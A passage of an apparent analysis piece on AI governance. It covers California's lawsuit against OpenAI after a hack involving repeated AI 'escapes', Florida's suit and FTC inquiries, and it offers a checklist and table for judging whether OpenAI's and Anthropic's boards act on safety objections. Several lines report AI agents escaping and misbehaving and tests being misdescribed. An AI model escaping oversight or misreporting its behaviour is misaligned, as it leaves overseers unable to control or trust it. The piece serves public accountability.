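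The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 escapes, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

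OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new process for identifying misbehaving agents, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about the industry is fair, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests.

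The nuisance claim is more ambitious. California has used nuisance law to make paint companies help pay for removing lead from old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend it to opioid marketing. OpenAI could argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state would answer that escapes kept happening and that nobody outside the company knows how many.

The complaint names no director, but it includes up to 100 unnamed defendants, a standard device in California that would let the state add people later. Even if the state adds no one, its lawyers can seek emails, internal messages and sworn testimony, much more than a stockholder can normally inspect. That evidence could show what the SSC knew before July.

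The Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and Stan reported in June that 42 state attorneys general were examining OpenAI's treatment of users. Florida's suit, filed on June 1, names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman and OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

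Suits like Florida's may tempt executives to discourage written warnings, since each one could end up in court. A board should resist this, because a written warning with a reasoned answer is good evidence for the company, and employees can testify about a warning even if nobody wrote it down.

### A test for outsiders

Journalists, investors and customers can't subpoena anyone, but they can ask for documents that a working board would already have:

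- the resolution or contract that defines the safety committee's powers
- the dates of its meetings and the number of releases it reviewed
- the number of times safety advisers objected, and what happened each time
- the committee's budget and the number of people who work only for it
- for each serious incident, the dates on which staff and directors learned of it

A company can have good reasons not to describe its models or security weaknesses. Those reasons don't apply to counts and dates, especially if the company publishes them six months afterwards. Kolter revealed under oath how many delays the SSC had formally requested, and no obvious harm followed.

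A recorded delay, particularly a long or expensive one that management opposed, is the best sign that the board takes safety warnings seriously. Dedicated staff for the committee are another good sign. So is a written answer to a safety objection, because someone had to deal with the objection's substance even if they rejected it.

Some things that companies like to publicise are much weaker evidence. Eminent directors may know little about AI, and a statement that a release had "committee oversight" may describe a ten-minute briefing. A record without objections could mean that every model was safe or that nobody dared to object. A delay announced by the chief executive shows restraint by management, but the board may have had no influence on it. Outside testing is valuable, but it checks the models rather than the board. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*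 announced that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations could tell the public a lot about the models without finding out whether the directors read the results.

| What to look for | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The documents that define who can stop a release | Memorandum public; the SSC's founding resolution and approval contract are not | Charter and safety policy public; the trust agreement was unpublished in October 2026 |
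| A delay that directors imposed | Two formal requests; models, dates and lengths unknown | None known; the board may have acted privately |
| Staff who work only for the overseers | None visible | Unknown |
| Written answers to dissent | The advisory group's reasoning is recorded internally; whether directors answer objections is unknown | Unknown |
| Prompt reports of incidents to directors | Unknown for the weeks before the break-in | The 2025 policy required some reports to the board; whether they arrived is unknown |

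OpenAI does better on the second row, but largely because Musk sued it. Anthropic has had no comparable trial, so its blank entries are not evidence that its board is passive.

Anthropic's listing should make some information about its board public. Before its first annual stockholder meeting as a public company, it will normally have to disclose how often the board met, which directors missed more than a quarter of their meetings and how the board oversees risk. Companies often describe their risk oversight in terms general enough to fit any business. At the meeting, a stockholder can ask Anthropic how many times its safety advisers objected to a release that year and how many of those objections reached the board.
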